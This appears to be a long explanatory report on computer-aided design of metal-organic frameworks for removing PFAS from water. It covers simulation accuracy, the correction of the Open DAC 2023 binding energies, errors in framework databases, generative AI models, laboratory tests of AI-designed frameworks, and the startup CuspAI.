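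Quantum-mechanical calculations serve as a check. The usual method, density functional theory (DFT), calculates the energy from the distribution of the electrons. It can describe bonds forming and breaking, but the computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms. *CoRE MOF DB*, a paper by Zhao, Brabson and colleagues (2025) on a database of frameworks, reports that the unit cell of chromium MIL-101 has more than 3,500 atoms. For the iron version, *Review of Recent Computational Research on the Adsorption of PFASs* describes how researchers calculated PFOA's binding to a small cluster of iron and oxygen cut from the crystal instead of modelling the whole crystal.

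### Why PFAS in water is harder than carbon dioxide in air

Carbon dioxide is a small, rigid molecule with no net charge, whereas PFOS is charged and has a flexible chain. To bind inside a framework, PFOS has to shed some of the water around it and push some of the water out of the pore. The binding energy is what remains after these large, opposing energy changes nearly cancel.

Charge makes the cancellation harder to calculate accurately. Two opposite unit charges half a nanometre apart have an attraction energy of about 280 kilojoules per mole in a vacuum, but only about 3.5 in bulk water, whose molecules turn to screen the charges. In a pore, the value lies somewhere between, depending on how much water the pore contains. Sodium, calcium and sulfate ions add to the screening and compete for the same sites, and a simulation has to run long enough for them to spread out properly.

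The low concentration of PFAS in water is also hard to simulate. At the American limit of 4 parts per trillion, there is one PFOS molecule for about 7 trillion water molecules, so a simulation would need a cube of water about 6 micrometres wide to contain a single PFOS molecule. *Hierarchical Deep Research for Physically Grounded System-Level Materials Design* (2025) simulated PFAS near a coated surface using about 7,200 water molecules. One PFOS molecule in that much water amounts to nearly 4 grams per litre, about a billion times the limit.

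Researchers therefore calculate the free energy of binding, ΔG, for one molecule and work out the behaviour at low concentration from that. The binding strength K in the Langmuir formula follows

K ∝ exp(−ΔG/RT).

At 25 °C, RT is 2.48 kilojoules per mole, so an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in ΔG (2.48 × ln 10) changes the predicted K, and with it the affinity, tenfold. A filter bed predicted to last for 100,000 bed volumes might last for 10,000, or for a million. Chemists often count a calculation as accurate if it comes within 1 kilocalorie (4.2 kilojoules) per mole, but an error of that size still changes K by a factor of five.

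Most of the energies that DFT studies report for PFAS describe a single arrangement of atoms and are not free energies. *Metal–Organic Frameworks, Covalent Organic Frameworks, and Metal–Covalent Organic Frameworks* warns that they generally omit or only approximate the effects of water and entropy. The review cites a binding energy of 178 kilocalories (745 kilojoules) per mole for PFAS on the chromium sites of a composite framework. Using that value as ΔG in the formula would multiply K by about 10¹³⁰. Researchers can use such a number to help identify which site in a framework binds PFAS best, but not to predict how much PFAS the framework would remove from water.

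One way to obtain a real free energy is umbrella sampling, which *Molecular-Scale Insights into the Interactions between Perfluoroalkyl Substances and Polyethylene* applies to PFAS on plastic. The simulation pulls the molecule towards the surface and uses an artificial spring to hold it near each of a series of distances. The researchers use how far the molecule strays from each distance to reconstruct the free energy along the whole path. *Hierarchical Deep Research for Physically Grounded System-Level Materials Design* uses 25 distances, from 0.4 to 2.8 nanometres, with sodium ions to balance the charge, and treats its results only as a tentative ranking. Each material needs its own set of simulations with thousands of water molecules, so the method is practical for a handful of candidates but not for thousands.

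### Screening frameworks for PFAS

The largest published screening of real metal-organic frameworks for a short-chain PFAS uses Widom insertion instead. In *High-Throughput Computational Exploration of MOFs for Short-Chain PFAS Removal*, Zhang, Bonakala and colleagues (2026) looked for frameworks that would hold PFBA, which has four carbon atoms, like PFBS, and a carboxylate head, like GenX.

Zhang and colleagues started with 18,559 structures and dropped those with openings narrower than 0.4 nanometres, leaving 13,305. They then calculated the Henry coefficient of water and discarded every framework above a low threshold, because water would occupy the sites meant for PFBA. This left 2,553 frameworks, of which 174 bound PFBA by more than 70 kilojoules per mole and had a selectivity (the Henry coefficient of PFBA divided by that of water) above 100 million. Removing structures with rare-earth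 metals left 156. From these, they chose six that looked stable in water and possible to make, judging by the literature.

These calculations all used the Universal Force Field (UFF) and treated the frameworks as rigid. When the researchers repeated the calculation for the last six with a machine-learned force field and let the frameworks change shape, the selectivities fell sharply.

| Material | Selectivity, classical force field | Selectivity, machine-learned force field | Kept |
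|---|---|---|---|
| STA-15 | 910 billion | 0.0046 | no |
| Al-fumarate | 1.3 billion | 7,100 | yes |
| MIL-53-Al | 1.1 billion | 600 | no |
| Fe-CFA-6 | 650 million | 130,000 | yes |
| BUT-55 | 280 million | 9,500 | yes |
| ZnCID-25 | 130 million | 17,000 | yes |

The top three materials in the classical ranking came last in the new one. STA-15, an aluminophosphate rather than a true metal-organic framework, had been by far the best but was now selective for water over PFBA. Most of the change came from water, which bound to STA-15 almost as strongly as PFBA did under the better force field. Water also made MIL-53-Al shrink by a third, as earlier experiments had shown. Since the researchers rechecked only six materials, nobody knows how many good frameworks the classical calculation had wrongly excluded.

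Zhang and colleagues also compared the machine-learned force field with DFT for one PFBA molecule per pore. The binding energies differed by 5 to 9 percent, or 6 to 8 kilojoules per mole, which is enough to change an affinity ten- or twentyfold. The machine-learned force field makes binding too strong in Fe-CFA-6, which eventually ranked first, and too weak in the other five frameworks. Fe-CFA-6's eightfold lead over ZnCID-25 could easily be an artefact of these errors.

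Across the 2,553 frameworks, PFBA bound most strongly in dense frameworks with narrow pores. Those with larger internal surface areas tended to bind it more weakly, even though frameworks are often advertised by their surface area. But Widom insertion doesn't account for how long PFBA takes to enter a pore, so a pore that it would need days to enter can score as well as one that fills in a minute. In laboratory tests, the narrow-pored DUT-67 adsorbed PFOA much more slowly than the wide-pored MIP-206.

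Other researchers have screened covalent organic frameworks, porous crystals with organic building blocks and usually no metal. Mottern, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for PFAS Adsorption in Three-Dimensional Covalent Organic Frameworks*, calculated the ratio of Henry coefficients for PFOA and water in 96 of them. Nitrogen-based frameworks with moderate porosity tended to perform best. The researchers then added fluorinated groups or amines to ten frameworks. Both strengthened the binding, but in narrow pores they could take up the space that PFOA needed. An earlier study, described by Mottern and colleagues, used Monte Carlo results for PFBA to train a machine-learning model, which then predicted the performance of 65,000 hypothetical covalent frameworks.

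None of these studies made the materials that scored best in simulation and tested them on PFAS. Mottern and colleagues checked their model of PFOA against its measured density (1,830 kilograms per cubic metre calculated, 1,800 measured), but this tests how PFOA molecules interact with one another, not with a framework or water.

Both the PFBA and the PFOA screening also use the neutral acid, with its hydrogen still attached. Mottern and colleagues reason that hardly any water enters a water-repelling pore, so PFOA inside it would be neutral, and they say that wider pores may need a charged model. But the molecule arrives from water, where it is charged. PFBA is such a strong acid that at pH 7 no more than about one molecule in a million is neutral. Putting the hydrogen back takes at least 34 kilojoules per mole, roughly half the binding energy that Zhang and colleagues required. This energy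 is the same for every framework, so including it might not change the ranking of water-repelling pores. The method cannot find frameworks that work by attracting the charged head, as several of the best ones in the laboratory do. The filter against water probably removes many of those too, since their nodes hold water until PFAS displaces it.

Calculation and experiment can be loosely compared in one case, magnesium MOF-74. *First principles study of perfluoroalkyl substance adsorption in M-MOF-74 metal organic frameworks* uses DFT and finds that neutral PFOA, PFOS and a two-carbon PFAS can adsorb strongly in frameworks of the MOF-74 family, including the magnesium version. Yet magnesium MOF-74 was one of the frameworks that took up no measurable PFBS in Li and colleagues' tests. The results do not directly contradict each other because the molecules differ, but water on the metal sites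 would explain the difference in adsorption.

### Machine-learned force fields and Open DAC 2025

A machine-learned force field is a neural network that takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them. It is trained on many DFT calculations and then produces similar results in a small fraction of the computing time. Its accuracy depends on how closely the training data resemble the system being simulated.

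The largest set of such data for metal-organic frameworks, Open DAC 2025, concerns the capture of carbon dioxide from air. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset, which researchers built at Meta, Georgia Tech, CuspAI and two other institutions, both American. It contains nearly 60 million DFT calculations on about 15,000 frameworks with carbon dioxide, water, nitrogen or oxygen in their pores. Each calculation gives the energy and forces for one arrangement of atoms. CuspAI contributed 460 frameworks, selected from 53,000 that its generative model had proposed. The company also has its own simulation software, kUPS.

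On frameworks held back for testing, the project's best machine-learned force field had an average error of 7.4 kilojoules per mole in the adsorption energy, compared with 15 for the best one trained on the 2023 version of the dataset. If an error of 7.4 carried over unchanged into the free energy, the predicted affinity would be off by a factor of 20.

Averages over many positions can be more accurate than that. Sriram and colleagues compared calculated Henry coefficients with measured ones in three frameworks (UiO-66, HKUST-1 and MOF-5). For carbon dioxide, the best machine-learned force field was off by 1.4 kilojoules per mole, or a factor of about 1.8, and UFF was off by 2.9, or a factor of about 3. Repeated measurements of the same framework differed by about 1.5 kilojoules per mole on average, so further improvement would be hard to detect by experiment.

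For nitrogen, however, two versions of *UMA* (2025), Meta's general-purpose force field, predicted adsorption less accurately than UFF, a formula more than 30 years old. Both versions were trained on the carbon dioxide and water data but not on the nitrogen data. Nitrogen is a much simpler molecule than any PFAS, and Open DAC 2025 includes no PFAS among its four gases. Using such a force field on PFOS or GenX would therefore probably require new DFT calculations with those molecules in the pores, together with water and ions.

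Frameworks that change shape are also difficult to simulate. In 15.8 percent of the cases that Sriram and colleagues compared, letting the framework move changed the adsorption energy by more than 4.8 kilojoules per mole. In a separate test on 59 deformable frameworks, the force field trained on all the data did worse than guessing the average every time. The dataset also keeps the unit cell's size fixed, so it contains no examples of a framework that shrinks around water, as MIL-53-Al does.

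### The correction of Open DAC 2023

The 2023 dataset had attracted attention partly because it listed promising materials. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported about 38 million DFT calculations. In 135 of 5,961 defect-free frameworks, carbon dioxide bound more strongly than water did, with a binding energy above 50 kilojoules per mole. Such materials could capture carbon dioxide from humid air without amines, which oxidise in today's sorbents.

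Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025) concluded in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”* that the recommended materials were artefacts. Using the same kind of DFT, they found one framework that met the criteria, and it was not on the list of 135.

They found an error in how the project had calculated binding energies. A binding energy is the energy of the framework with the molecule inside minus the energy of the empty framework. DFT moves the atoms of the empty framework until their energy reaches a minimum, but a lower minimum may lie nearby, and adding a molecule can shift the atoms into it. The calculation then counts the framework's own drop in energy as binding. If carbon dioxide really binds by 30 kilojoules per mole and the framework drops by 40, the result is 70, and a mediocre material looks excellent. The remedy is to remove the molecule, minimize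 the energy of the empty framework again and use the lowest energy found. With this step, the binding energies lay between −50 and −10 kilojoules per mole, the usual range in experiments. The 2023 values had run from −100 to +75.

Jin and colleagues also objected to the structures. Their checking software flagged about 40 percent of those underlying the dataset as having a net electrical charge, which a real crystal cannot have. They left these out, along with frameworks that had unpaired electrons or more than 500 atoms in the unit cell, so their single hit comes from a smaller pool than the original 135. They acknowledged that the 2024 paper had mentioned both problems as possible pitfalls.

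The Open DAC team corrected the energies in the 2025 dataset by letting each empty framework settle again after removing the molecule. Sriram and colleagues state that the new adsorption energies supersede those of 2023. The typical binding energy weakened by more than 9.6 kilojoules per mole, which is roughly a fiftyfold change in affinity. *Comparing Classical and Machine Learning Force Fields for Modeling Deformation* also calls the extra step necessary to avoid overestimating binding.

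The team kept the flagged frameworks because DFT had treated each one as neutral overall and because they question how reliable the checks are, but they also offer a filtered version of the data. Their own results lend some support to the critics. The force field trained on the filtered data did much better on the 59 deformable frameworks than the one trained on all the data, although it was slightly less accurate on the main energy test.

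### Errors in framework databases

Most screening studies draw on the same few collections of crystal structures, above all the CoRE MOF ("computation-ready, experimental") database. In 2025 several groups reported that a large share of the structures were not ready for computation. Hydrogen atoms scatter X-rays weakly, so they are often missing from the files. Software that automatically removes solvent from the structures sometimes deletes an ion too. Some crystals are disordered, and their files list the same atom in two places.

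The error rates depend on the version of the database and the strictness of the check. *MOFChecker*, which describes the software that Jin and colleagues used, reports that 11.8 percent of the structures in the 2014 database failed the geometry checks and 32.5 percent failed the charge checks. *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture* reports severe errors in about 46 percent of the about 19,000 structures in the later version, based on automatic and manual comparison with the original publications.

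Such errors are especially harmful when screening for the strongest binders, because the faulty structures tend to rank near the top. A node missing its hydrogen atoms may attract molecules far more strongly than the real node would, and the structures that Jin and colleagues discarded did give unrealistically high binding energies. The danger may be even greater for PFAS than for carbon dioxide, since a spurious charge on the framework acts directly on a charged molecule.

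Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the CoRE MOF database in response. It now holds more than 40,000 structures in two parts, one ready for computation and one not. To enter the first part, a structure must pass both MOFChecker and an older method that detects atoms with too many or too few neighbours. About 60 percent of the experimental structures failed, as did about half of the 2019 database when the team retested it. They also removed structures from retracted papers, since paper mills had published several hundred fabricated frameworks. Finally, they added machine-learning estimates of stability in water.

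The checks are sometimes wrong. When the developers of MOFChecker reviewed 200 structures that had passed, they found errors in 2.5 percent, and of 300 that had failed, 8 percent were correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of SBMOF-1, a framework known for separating xenon from krypton unusually well. It ended up in the "not ready" part because the older method uses a calcium radius that makes part of the crystal look detached.

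## From lists of possible frameworks to AI that generates them

Screening can only find frameworks that are already on a list, and the CoRE MOF database lists only those that chemists have made. To find new ones, researchers first used computers to assemble frameworks from known parts. Later they searched sets of combinations too large to assemble in full. Since about 2020 they have trained generative models that propose new linkers or whole crystals. The searches have grown from about a hundred thousand frameworks to hundreds of trillions, but chemists have made and tested very few of these designs.

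### Hypothetical databases

*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes how Wilmer and colleagues built a database of 137,953 hypothetical frameworks in the early 2010s. They took 102 building blocks from the crystal structures of existing frameworks and joined them step by step at their connection points. To check the method, they rebuilt several known frameworks, including HKUST-1, and the atoms were within 0.01 nanometres of their measured positions on average. They then screened the database for methane storage and found more than 300 frameworks with a predicted capacity higher than any that had been measured.

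The database was less varied than its size suggests. The program did not set the overall pattern, or net, in advance, and 90 percent of the frameworks ended up on the same one, a simple cubic net called pcu in which each node has six neighbours. Later programs start from a net and select nodes and linkers that fit it. Colón, Gómez-Gualdrón and Snurr used one of these programs, ToBaCCo, to build 13,512 frameworks on 41 nets. In a later study using ToBaCCo, frameworks with identical building blocks but different nets differed by up to 150 litres in the methane they could deliver per litre of framework.

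A database of hypothetical frameworks also led to one of the best laboratory confirmations so far. Boyd and colleagues generated more than 325,000 frameworks on a computer and screened them for capturing carbon dioxide from humid power-plant exhaust. They found a recurring arrangement of atoms in the pore that selectively binds carbon dioxide even when water is present. They made two of the frameworks in the laboratory, and both performed as predicted. They didn't use a generative model, so their result is a useful standard for judging later AI systems.

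### Searching trillions of combinations

The number of possible frameworks grows quickly because it is a product. Take an inventory, invented here for illustration, of 1,200 nets, 500 nodes and 1,000 linkers, and suppose that each net has two node positions and two linker positions to fill. The number of combinations is

1,200 × 500² × 1,000² = 3 × 10¹⁴,

or 300 trillion. A library with only 2,700 entries thus defines 300 trillion frameworks, and a third linker position would multiply the number by another thousand.

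The product is larger than the number of different frameworks that are possible. A node with twelve connection points does not fit a position with four neighbours, and some linkers are too long or too bent to close the rings in a net. Also, swapping the occupants of two equivalent positions gives the same framework. *Rapid Design of Top-Performing Metal-Organic Frameworks with Qualitative Representations of Building Blocks* (2023) gives a smaller, real example with a single net, 7 and 4 choices for the nodes, and 41 and 42 for the linkers. Of the 48,216 combinations, 47,740 passed the geometry checks, presumably because the researchers had chosen parts to suit the net.

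Hundreds of trillions of frameworks are too many to simulate. In *A generative artificial intelligence framework based on a molecular diffusion model* (Park, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a Monte Carlo simulation of carbon dioxide in one framework took up to six hours on one processor core. At six hours each, simulating 300 trillion frameworks would take a million cores about 200,000 years.

Researchers can use an evolutionary algorithm to search such a space without scoring most of the frameworks in it. The computer writes each framework as a short code, such as net 17 with nodes 204 and 31 and linkers 8 and 660. It starts with a random set, scores each framework and drops the worst. It then makes new frameworks by swapping parts between the remaining ones or changing a part at random, and repeats this for many generations. In 2016, *Materials design by evolutionary optimization of functional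 groups in metal-organic frameworks* applied this method to 141 known frameworks, varying the chemical groups attached inside their pores, which gave a search space of 1.65 trillion structures. The algorithm found 1,035 with exceptional carbon dioxide uptake, all derived from 23 of the original frameworks.

Lee and colleagues extended the search to whole frameworks in *Computational Screening of Trillions of Metal-Organic Frameworks for High-Performance Methane Storage* (2021), using an evolutionary algorithm and machine learning to search more than 100 trillion possibilities. In this kind of search, a model trained on some simulated frameworks predicts the scores of others almost instantly. Their program, PORMAKE, tabulates the geometry of every building block and net separately, so it can rule out a bad fit without assembling the crystal.

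They found 964 frameworks with a calculated working capacity of more than 200 litres of methane per litre of material. Working capacity is the amount of gas a tank can release as its pressure drops from full to empty. Of these, 96 exceeded the record at the time, 208 litres.

The "trillions" in the title refers to the number of frameworks in the search space, not the number simulated. If a methane simulation takes about as long as Park and colleagues' carbon dioxide simulations, a million cores running for a year could simulate only about 1.5 billion frameworks, or 0.0015 percent of the space. The actual number must have been far smaller. The rest were searched only in the sense that the algorithm could have reached them, and it could easily have missed a framework that the model underrated.

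### How a generative model makes a framework

An evolutionary algorithm of this kind can only recombine the parts in its library. A generative model learns patterns from known structures and can propose linkers or entire crystals that are not in any library.

Many recent systems use diffusion. During training, the computer takes a known structure x₀, written as numbers for the positions of the atoms, their elements and the shape of the unit cell. It then mixes in random noise ε:

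xₜ = √aₜ·x₀ + √(1 − aₜ)·ε.

The number aₜ falls from 1 to 0 as the step t increases, so the structure is intact at the start and only noise is left at the end. A neural network is trained to estimate the noise in the noisy version xₜ. Once it can do this well at every noise level, the computer can run the process backwards. It starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until the numbers describe a structure.

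Flow models are closely related. They learn the velocity at which each number should move to get from noise to a structure. In the simplest version, the path is a straight line,

xₜ = (1 − t)·noise + t·structure,

and the velocity to learn is the structure minus the noise.

Metal-organic frameworks are difficult for both methods because their unit cells often contain hundreds or thousands of atoms. Many systems therefore treat each node or linker as one object. *The rise of generative AI for metal-organic framework design and synthesis* (Duan, Nandy and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these systems. MOFDiff places rigid building blocks in space and then aligns them into a crystal. About 30 percent of its structures are new and chemically valid. MOFFlow-2 first writes the building blocks as text. A flow model then determines each block's position and orientation, and how to twist its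 flexible bonds.

Another approach, used by CoFi-MOF in *Coarse-to-Fine MOF Generation with Periodic U-DiT and Verifier-Guided Linker Editing* (2026), is to generate the shape of the pores first and then search for nodes and linkers that would produce it. The system can try several chemical versions of the same pore and check whether the openings have the intended width. This would be a natural way to design a pore around a PFAS tail, but the results so far do not show that the frameworks are stable, can be made or adsorb anything well.

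Language models work with text instead of coordinates. In the common SMILES notation, terephthalic acid, the linker in UiO-66, is written OC(=O)c1ccc(cc1)C(=O)O. A model trained on many such strings predicts each character from the ones before it, so it can write new molecules one character at a time. A language model can also write the composition of a framework, or run other programs that build and simulate it. Text is convenient for linkers, but it does not give the atoms' positions, so another program has to turn it into a crystal.

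### Steering the model towards a property

Without further instructions, a generative model produces frameworks that resemble its training data, whether or not they are useful. One way to steer a diffusion model is to train it with labels, for example the surface area of each framework, and to leave out some of the labels. The network then learns to estimate the noise both with a wanted property c and without it. During generation, the computer combines the two estimates:

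ε̂ = ε(x) + w·[ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

A larger w pushes the results more strongly towards the property but usually makes them less varied. MOFFUSION, which generates pore shapes, accepts such instructions as numbers, text, or a choice of metal or net.

Researchers can also train a separate model to predict the property and use its predictions to guide the generator. An early system, SmVAE, did this for carbon dioxide uptake. MOFA, a more recent system, generates linkers, simulates the frameworks built from them and retrains the generator on the results.

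All of this depends on how well the computer can predict the property, and for PFAS in water the predictions are poor. A large search makes the problem worse, because the best-looking design often has a large error in its favour. Suppose that 100,000 designs bind PFOS equally well, and that the errors in their predicted energies are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 6 kilojoules per mole. The top prediction will be about 4.4 standard deviations, or 26 kilojoules per mole, too strong, which makes its predicted binding strength K about 40,000 times too high. In practice some designs really are better than others, but a top score from a very large search is still suspect until a more accurate method or a laboratory test confirms it.

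### GHP-MOFassemble

Park and colleagues' system, GHP-MOFassemble, shows how quickly the number of candidates can shrink. To find frameworks that take up a lot of carbon dioxide at low pressure, they took 540 molecular fragments from the better frameworks in a database of hypothetical ones and used a diffusion model to generate 64,800 linkers containing them. After adding hydrogen atoms and removing unusable molecules, they had 12,305 linkers. They combined random sets of three linkers with one of three copper or zinc nodes, always on the pcu net, and varied how many copies of the net grew through one another.

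| Step | Designs left |
|---|---|
| Assembled frameworks | 120,000 |
| No atoms too close together | 78,796 |
| Bonds that the force field recognised as valid | 18,770 |
| High uptake predicted by a neural network | 364 |
| Shape stable in molecular dynamics | 102 |
| High uptake confirmed by Monte Carlo simulation | 6 |

The assembly took 33 minutes on 28 processor cores. The later steps took much longer for each framework, so the quicker checks came first.

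In the last step, the simulation confirmed high uptake for only 6 of the 102 stable frameworks, or about 6 percent, although the neural network had predicted it for all of them. This was partly because Park and colleagues had set a lenient threshold to avoid losing good designs. They report that the same uptake would put a framework in roughly the top 3 to 5 percent of the hypothetical database. The comparison is rough because the two sets of frameworks differ, but at this point the selection had done little better than picking frameworks from the old database at random.

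Duan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that chemists had yet to make and test the designs, so GHP-MOFassemble has no laboratory success rate.

### Generating every atom

Systems that assemble building blocks on a chosen net cannot discover a new net. In *Mofasa*, Šimkus, Christensen and colleagues (2025) therefore built a diffusion model that generates every atom and the unit cell together. The model works on a compressed description of the crystal, which another neural network turns back into atoms. The team trained it on about 14,000 structures from QMOF, a database of frameworks with quantum-mechanical calculations, and generated about 200,000 new ones.

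Of these, 52.9 percent passed MOFChecker's tests for structural errors. Only 80 percent of the training structures passed. In a sample of 100,000 generated frameworks, 40 percent passed and differed from the training data and from one another. Letting the atoms settle with a machine-learned force field raised that share to 46 percent.

Šimkus and colleagues also checked whether the model had rediscovered parts of real frameworks that were missing from its training data. Half of the 76 new nets it generated matched nets in experimental databases, and 437 of its 5,158 new nodes matched known ones. These matches are better evidence than a count of new structures because chemists had already made frameworks with those nets and nodes.

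Large frameworks were much harder to generate. For unit cells with 500 atoms, the share that passed MOFChecker fell to 5 percent, although it stayed above 40 percent when the researchers supplied the formulas and bonds of the building blocks. The unit cell of chromium MIL-101, which chemists have tested on PFAS, is about seven times that size. The generated pores also tended to be too small, and more of them than in the training data were closed to nitrogen, a much smaller molecule than PFOS.

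*GLASS* (2026) describes a newer model that does better on the same kind of test. For frameworks with up to 150 atoms per unit cell, 74.8 percent of its structures passed MOFChecker. *GLASS* attributes this mainly to the model reliably generating familiar frameworks. When the model compressed and rebuilt structures, the typical error in atom positions was 0.002 nanometres for structures from its training data and 0.12 nanometres, nearly the length of a carbon-carbon bond, for structures it had not seen. A high pass rate can therefore mean that a model stays close to known frameworks.

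### Designs made in the laboratory

*AI agents for MOFs and COFs discovery* (2026) notes that computational predictions still rarely guide experiments directly. There are now several exceptions, but in most of them researchers tested only whether a design could be made, not whether it worked as intended.

MOFGen, from 2025, has produced the most AI-generated frameworks. A language model proposes compositions, and a diffusion model turns them into crystal structures. Quantum-mechanical calculations and models that predict whether a framework can be made then narrow the selection. The system generated hundreds of thousands of structures. Chemists used a robotic laboratory to search for suitable reaction conditions and made five of the designs within a few weeks, some in a few days. That is fast, but Duan and colleagues do not report how many designs failed or compare predicted with measured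 adsorption. The five successes show that the system can propose frameworks that chemists can make, but not how often it does so.

Another diffusion model places building blocks on a given net. Its developers made one new material in the laboratory from a top-ranked design with zinc nodes and a sulfur-containing linker. They confirmed its structure by X-ray diffraction and measured how it behaved when heated and how much nitrogen it took up. Nitrogen uptake shows that the pores are open, which an adsorbent needs, but it is weak evidence of how well the material will separate one substance from another.

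Some of the work published in 2026 comes closer to a full test, though not all of it uses generative AI. In *End-To-End Discovery of MOFs for Ambient CH4 Adsorption*, Darù, Ling and colleagues (2026) combined data mining, machine-learned predictions of adsorption and automatic construction of structures. They designed and made two new zinc frameworks, UCHI-1 and UCHI-2, with improved methane uptake and selectivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure. This is one of the strongest results of the year because the team measured in the laboratory the same property they had searched for by computer.

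The closest match between prediction and measurement is for a catalyst. *Researchers Use AI for the Precise Design of Efficient Hydrogen Catalysts* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a team at Guangdong University of Technology screened more than 130,000 virtual frameworks for producing hydrogen from water with sunlight. The team made the framework that its model ranked highest. Its measured activity was within 4.18 percent of the prediction and 15.8 percent higher than that of the reference material. The model was trained on laboratory measurements of similar catalysts, and the chosen design was a new combination of groups on a known type of linker. No comparable collection of measurements exists for PFAS at drinking-water concentrations, so a similar model would have much less training data.

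The language-model work has also produced a real crystal. *A chemical language model for reticular materials design* (2026) describes a model, Nexerra, that generates linkers. The researchers assembled one of its linkers with zirconium nodes on the computer, but made the corresponding framework, CU-525, with hafnium, which behaves very similarly. The measured structure was close to the design. However, they made the linker using a procedure published in 2011, so the molecule was not new.

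In *Large language model agents accelerate inverse design of metal-organic frameworks*, Hu and colleagues (2026) report making frameworks that their language-model agents had designed to separate gases. They examined the products with an electron microscope, which shows the crystals' size and shape but not whether they separate gases.

There is good evidence that chemists can make some AI-generated frameworks, but much weaker evidence that generative AI finds better adsorbents than ordinary screening. Boyd and colleagues had already made two frameworks, designed by computer without a generative model, that performed as predicted. None of the laboratory results above concerns PFAS.

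### Trivial variants and impossible crystals

Critics of generated frameworks worry that many are either slight variations on known materials or impossible to make. Duan and colleagues describe these problems as a trade-off, because a model that stays close to its training data repeats known chemistry, while one that moves too far from it produces unphysical structures.

Trivial variants are easy to miss because researchers usually count new frameworks automatically. Šimkus and colleagues counted a framework as new if no training structure had the same combination of node, linker, net and number of interwoven copies. Adding a single carbon atom to a linker would be enough to make a framework count as new, and they caution that the definition needs careful interpretation. A small variation could still be valuable in a water filter if it strengthened binding or made the framework cheaper, but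 thousands of variations on one framework do not provide thousands of independent chances of success.

Results from ordinary screening strongly support the second worry. Chung and Lah cite a re-examination of the top designs from eight large screening studies, which found that 52 percent of those designs were chemically invalid. Unlike experimental files, hypothetical frameworks rarely have missing atoms or atoms listed in two places, but they may contain a metal in an implausible charge state or with the wrong number of neighbours. A generative model trained on such structures can learn to reproduce these errors.

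Researchers have responded by adding checks before, during and after generation. *A Database of Ultrastable MOFs Reassembled from Stable Fragments* (2022) builds hypothetical frameworks from pieces of frameworks known to be stable. Another method compares the symmetry of the nodes and linkers with that of each net and discards poor matches before building any frameworks. In tests on ten known materials, it narrowed the possible nets for one of them, MOF-841, from fifteen to the correct one. For crystals in general, researchers at MIT have developed CrysVCD, a component that makes generative models more likely to produce stable, practical materials. Winn (2026), in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*, reports that it could save time and money otherwise spent weeding out unusable designs.

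MOFChecker can reject many faulty structures afterwards, but passing it does not mean that a framework will form. It is also sensitive to small displacements and can reject physically reasonable structures, as Šimkus and colleagues note. In short molecular dynamics simulations of 1,000 Mofasa designs, 4.7 percent expanded so rapidly that the simulation failed. Most of the rest kept roughly the same volume, but the simulations lasted only 50 picoseconds and contained no water, so they cannot show whether a framework would survive in a filter bed.

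Even a stable framework may not form under the conditions chemists try. The linker and metal can instead combine into another crystal or a shapeless solid. In *ActMOF*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 95 microwave syntheses of an aluminium framework called MOF-321. They varied the amounts of metal, base and water, the time and the temperature, and 28 of the syntheses gave no product. Their measure of crystal quality varied by about 30 percent when they reloaded the same sample, so small differences in quality between recipes mean little.

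They used the results to train a statistical model that suggests which conditions to try next. With its help, they obtained crystalline products for all six related aluminium frameworks they attempted, within 12 experiments each. In a computer benchmark based on the MOF-321 experiments, the best statistical models did better than language models working alone. But chemists had already made all six frameworks, which all used the same type of aluminium node. A new design with an unfamiliar node or a linker that nobody has made could take much longer.

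## CuspAI, Kemira and their agreement of July 2025

Max Welling and Chad Edwards founded CuspAI in 2024 to design new materials with generative AI. They started with metal-organic frameworks and first targeted carbon dioxide rather than PFAS. Welling, a physicist by training, is a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam and had been a vice president at Qualcomm and then at Microsoft. Edwards is a British chemist who had worked on partnerships at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum.

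### From carbon capture to a wider business

CuspAI launched publicly in June 2024 with $30 million from investors. The University of Amsterdam's *Science Park start-up raises $30 million to tackle climate change* (2024) describes the company's aim as developing materials that capture carbon dioxide from the air or chimneys. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the London firm Hoxton Ventures led the funding round and Meta supplied computing resources. Edwards told Fortune (2024) that such materials could offset some of the emissions from AI data centres.

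In an interview for IO+'s *Investment of the month* (2024), Welling said the technology did not exist yet. He expected to have a team by September and a fully working platform in about a year. He had chosen metal-organic frameworks partly because they have many socially useful applications, including carbon capture and hydrogen storage. They also suited machine learning, since chemists can build them from many different atoms and tune them for a purpose. He would consider the mission accomplished once CuspAI's computer-generated molecules performed as predicted in the laboratory and large companies were making them at scale.

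By March 2025 CuspAI had designed its first set of materials, and an unnamed speciality chemicals company was making and testing prototypes, according to *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI ‘godfathers’* (Kahn, 2025). If work began in September 2024 as planned, the designs took about six months. CuspAI doesn't intend to manufacture the materials itself. Its partners make and test them, while CuspAI keeps part of the intellectual property and earns licence fees and royalties on sales. It therefore needs partners that have factories and customers, as Kemira does.

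CuspAI raised $100 million in its next funding round, the Series A, in September 2025. The US venture firm New Enterprise Associates and Singapore's state investor Temasek led the round, and SiliconANGLE's *CuspAI raises $100M to build AI ‘search engine’ to transform materials science* (2025) also lists Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai among the investors. One source valued the company at $520 million, according to *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million in new venture capital* (Kahn, 2025), but CuspAI declined to comment. The company had about 30 employees at the time. It raised $450 million in a further round in 2026, according to *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026).

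### What is public about the design system

In its review of 2025, CuspAI describes its method as a loop of generation, simulation and experiment. Its website, *Join the materials discovery revolution*, adds a first step, in which the customer defines the properties it needs, and a last step, scaling up to production. The order is much the same as in MOFGen and other academic systems, so the quality of the result depends on how well each step works, and CuspAI has disclosed much less about that.

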